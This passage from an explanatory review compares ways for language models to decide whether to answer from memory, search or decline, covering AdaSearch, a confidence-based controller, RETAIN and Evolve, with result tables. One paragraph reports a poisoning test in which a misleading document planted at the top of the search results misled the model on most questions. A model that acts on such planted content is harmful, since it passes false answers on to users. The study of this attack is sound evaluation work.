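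2. The trained model answers each question several times from memory. If at least half of its answers are right, the question gets the label "yes", and otherwise "no".
3. The model practises the decision by itself. It reasons briefly, says whether its knowledge is sufficient, and earns 1 if its verdict matches the label.

In use, a program first gives the model the decision prompt. Depending on the verdict, it then gives the model either a prompt to answer from memory or one that allows searching. The second prompt doesn't include the text from the decision.

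The main tests used seven sets of questions, with a copy of Wikipedia from 2018 to search. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model. The last column is the share of questions the model chose to answer without searching that it could in fact answer from memory:

| Training method | Right answers | Searches per question | Could answer from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 23.1% | 0 | 23% |
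| Search available, no charge for using it | 38.1% | 1.64 | – |
| Small penalty for each search | 33.2% | 0.77 | 36% |
| IKEA, an earlier method with several bonuses | 35.3% | 0.88 | 45% |
| AdaSearch | 36.0% | 1.08 | 45% |

When searching was free, the model searched for almost every question. *AdaSearch* made 34% fewer searches, and its accuracy was 2.1 percentage points lower. At $5 per 1,000 searches, the researchers estimate that the whole test would cost $279 instead of $424. *AdaSearch* also took about 20% less time on average, even though it added a step.

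The reward that penalized each search also missed its aim. It cut searches the most, but the model often failed to search when it needed to. A larger penalty reduced searches to 0.67 per question and accuracy to 32.1%.

AdaSearch's lead over IKEA is less certain. When the researchers sampled answers at random instead of always taking the most probable token, AdaSearch got 35.2% right and IKEA got 35.0%, though AdaSearch still made more accurate decisions overall. On Llama 3.2 3B, AdaSearch had a clearer lead in accuracy (39.0% to 37.5%).

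The last column of the table is the most worrying for users, because it shows that after saying "yes, my knowledge is sufficient", the model could answer correctly from memory less than half of the time. By the threshold rule, a model with that accuracy should answer only if a wrong answer loses less than about 0.8 points. Its true accuracy is probably somewhat higher, since the grading accepted only exact matches with the reference answers.

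A developer can make the verdicts stricter by changing the labels. When 90% of the answers to a question had to be right for a "yes", instead of 50%, the share rose from 45% to 56%. Accuracy rose to 36.8%, with 1.21 searches per question. But the model also ran searches on more than half of the questions it could have answered from memory, up from about a third.

Fewer searches can also make a system safer. The researchers placed a document designed to mislead the model at the top of the results of its first search. The attack succeeded for 77% of questions with AdaSearch and 92% with the model that searched freely. Both rates are high, but AdaSearch's was lower mainly because it searched less often.

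The models had at most 7 billion parameters, and a model that can answer only 23% of questions from memory can't skip many searches. A larger model could skip many more. AdaSearch also has no option to decline, so a "no" always leads to the prompt that allows searching, even if the question has no answer.

### Confidence that doesn't change what a model does

A model can produce a useful confidence score without acting on it. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, the scores that nine models gave themselves generally predicted whether their solutions were right. But the length of the models' written reasoning did not differ consistently between problems with high and low scores.

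The models showed a similar gap for declining in the open-rubric experiment. They declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. Comparing two of their own answers improved the same models' scores at these penalties. The models could therefore produce evidence that an answer was doubtful, but made too little use of it when deciding whether to answer.

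Obeso and colleagues found similar evidence with a linear probe attached to Llama 3.3 70B. The probe detected many invented details while the model was writing them. Training that rewards helpful answers may have weakened the connection between such signals and refusals. Alternatively, the probe may detect information that the network doesn't use to choose the next word.

An outside program can act on the scores instead. In the same study of nine models, the researchers built a controller, which they call a metacognitive harness, around Claude Sonnet 4.6:

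1. The model gives a feeling-of-knowing score.
2. It solves the problem and rates its solution.
3. A classifier that combines both scores decides whether to accept the solution or try again.
4. A new attempt sees the earlier answers, their ratings and the reasons for those ratings, but not the earlier reasoning, which might lead the model into the same mistake.
5. If there were several attempts, a separate call compares them and picks one, without seeing any of the scores.

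The last step does not use the scores because they barely differ between attempts at the same problem. Their typical spread was 0.05 within a problem and 0.27 across problems. They help identify problems that need more work, but not the right one among several solutions to the same problem.

On 1,859 problems, the controller raised accuracy from 48.3% to 56.9%. The average cost rose from $0.29 to $0.78 per problem. A method that always made four attempts and combined them reached 53.7% and cost $1.42. Most of the benefit came from problems on which the model was unsure of its first solution:

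| Rating of the first solution | Right at first | Right with the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 16% | 42% |
| Medium | 36% | 55% |
| High | 67% | 64% |

It is less clear how much of the gain depends on the scores. In a smaller test, the controller got 47.0% of problems right, compared with 45.7% when the same number of extra attempts were assigned at random, but with only 100 problems this difference could easily be chance. There is better evidence that the scores help in deciding when to stop. The first solution was right 77% of the time when the controller accepted it, compared with 43% when the program stopped at random.

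The method may not work for every model either. Of the nine models, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 had scores that met all of the researchers' standards for ranking and calibration. Gemma 4's score before solving had an AUROC of 0.534, hardly better than guessing.

The problems were in science, programming and reasoning about images, so the gain of 8.6 points is weak evidence about factual recall. A model can take a new approach when it retries a programming problem, but when it tries again to recall a birthday, it will often produce the same date, and it has little to check a different date against. Trying again should help most with facts that a model has encoded but doesn't recall at once. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking can often recover such facts. For other facts, the controller would have to search or decline.

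This controller does neither, because it always returns an answer. Its scores also might not be good enough to decide when to decline. A third of the first solutions to problems with high ratings were wrong, so their average accuracy of two thirds falls short of the threshold for c = 3.

### Systems that don't ask the model

Because self-assessment is unreliable, Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, search the model's training data for the fact instead. They used Pythia 12B, an older open model whose training data is public. Their system, RETAIN, finds the ten passages in that data most similar to the question. A copy of the model, trained for this purpose, judges whether each passage is sufficient to answer the question. If none is, the system outputs "I don't know". Otherwise, another trained copy is given the first sufficient passage and answers the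 question.

On a version of TriviaQA, RETAIN scored 58.6 on a measure that combines precision with the share of answerable questions it got right. The best methods that trained Pythia to decline without documents scored about 40. The paper's figures imply the following results for RETAIN and R-Tuning, one of those methods:

| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 39% | 61% | almost none |
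| RETAIN | 52% | 31% | 17% |

RETAIN was better because it gave more right answers and declined more often. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because only RETAIN could read documents before answering. Just adding the retrieved passages to the untrained model's prompt raised its score from 30.8 to 40.0, about level with the methods that trained the model to decline.

With a perfect knowledge check, the R-Tuning model would have given the same right answers and declined every question it got wrong. It would then have scored about 58, as well as RETAIN did. The result shows how poorly this model assessed its own knowledge, but it doesn't rule out that a better check on parametric knowledge could compete.

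RETAIN also uses "knowing" in a different sense, counting a question as answerable if the training text contains the answer, whether or not the model can recall it. Kusuma and colleagues criticise methods that treat a fact as unknown whenever the model doesn't always answer correctly, and report that the training text contained the answer to 94.7% of such questions. The share is the same across the whole test set, so Pythia's failure on a question didn't indicate whether its training text contained the answer.

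The approach requires access to that text, which most developers of leading models don't publish. Preparing Pythia's 207 billion tokens for the search took 240 hours on three powerful GPUs. A hundred times as much text would take the same GPUs nearly three years, although a large company could use many more of them. The text may also contain false claims, and a system that finds a matching passage would repeat the error and cite a source for it.

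*Evolve* (Hovagimian, 2026) moves as much knowledge as possible out of the model. A small model with 2 billion parameters works out what a question is about and looks up the topic in a store of short encyclopedia-style articles. If the store has nothing suitable, a larger model writes a new article, which the system keeps for later questions. Each article expires after a set time, from minutes for live prices to years for stable facts.

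On three sets of questions, 750 in total, the small model's accuracy rose from 20–33% to 60–84%. Reusing articles cut calls to the larger model by more than half. In a strict mode, the small model may use only the stored articles, which makes its answers easier to trace. In the other mode, it may also add what it knows, which again raises the question of whether it really knows it.

Even the strict mode still needs a knowledge check, because it depends on what the larger language model that writes the articles knows and on whether that model recognises its own gaps. If the model invents a date, every later user who asks will get that date from the store until someone corrects it or the article expires.

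Searching for every question can also make answers worse. In the tests for AdaSearch, Llama 3.2 3B correctly answered 16.2% of questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles when it answered directly, but only 8.3% with three retrieved documents in the prompt. A single search often can't find all the facts such a question needs, and irrelevant documents may then distract the model. On ordinary trivia, retrieved documents raised accuracy from 42.3% to 53.0%.

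### Costs and failures compared

| Design | Extra cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Answer every question | None | Gaps in the model's knowledge become wrong answers |
| Check, then answer or decline | One short call per question | Confident errors pass, and some known facts never reach the user |
| Check, then answer or search | One short call, and searches for some questions | Confident errors pass without a search |
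| Search for every question | At least one search per question | Irrelevant or malicious documents can displace a right answer |
| Look in the training text | An index of all that text, and a search per question | The developer may not have the text, or the text may be wrong |
| Keep a store written by a larger model | A call to the larger model for each new topic | The store preserves that model's errors |

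The check prevents the most searches when the model can answer most of its users' questions correctly. If 70% of questions pass, the system searches for only the other 30%, and the occasional unnecessary search hardly matters. A small model in a specialised field should search for nearly every question, so a developer might as well skip the check and always search.

When errors are very harmful, a "yes" from the model may never be reliable enough. With c = 9, the system in the 1,000-question example loses points by trusting a "yes". The developer could instead make the system search for every question and let the model answer only if the documents contain the answer. A person could then check a decision to decline by reading those documents.
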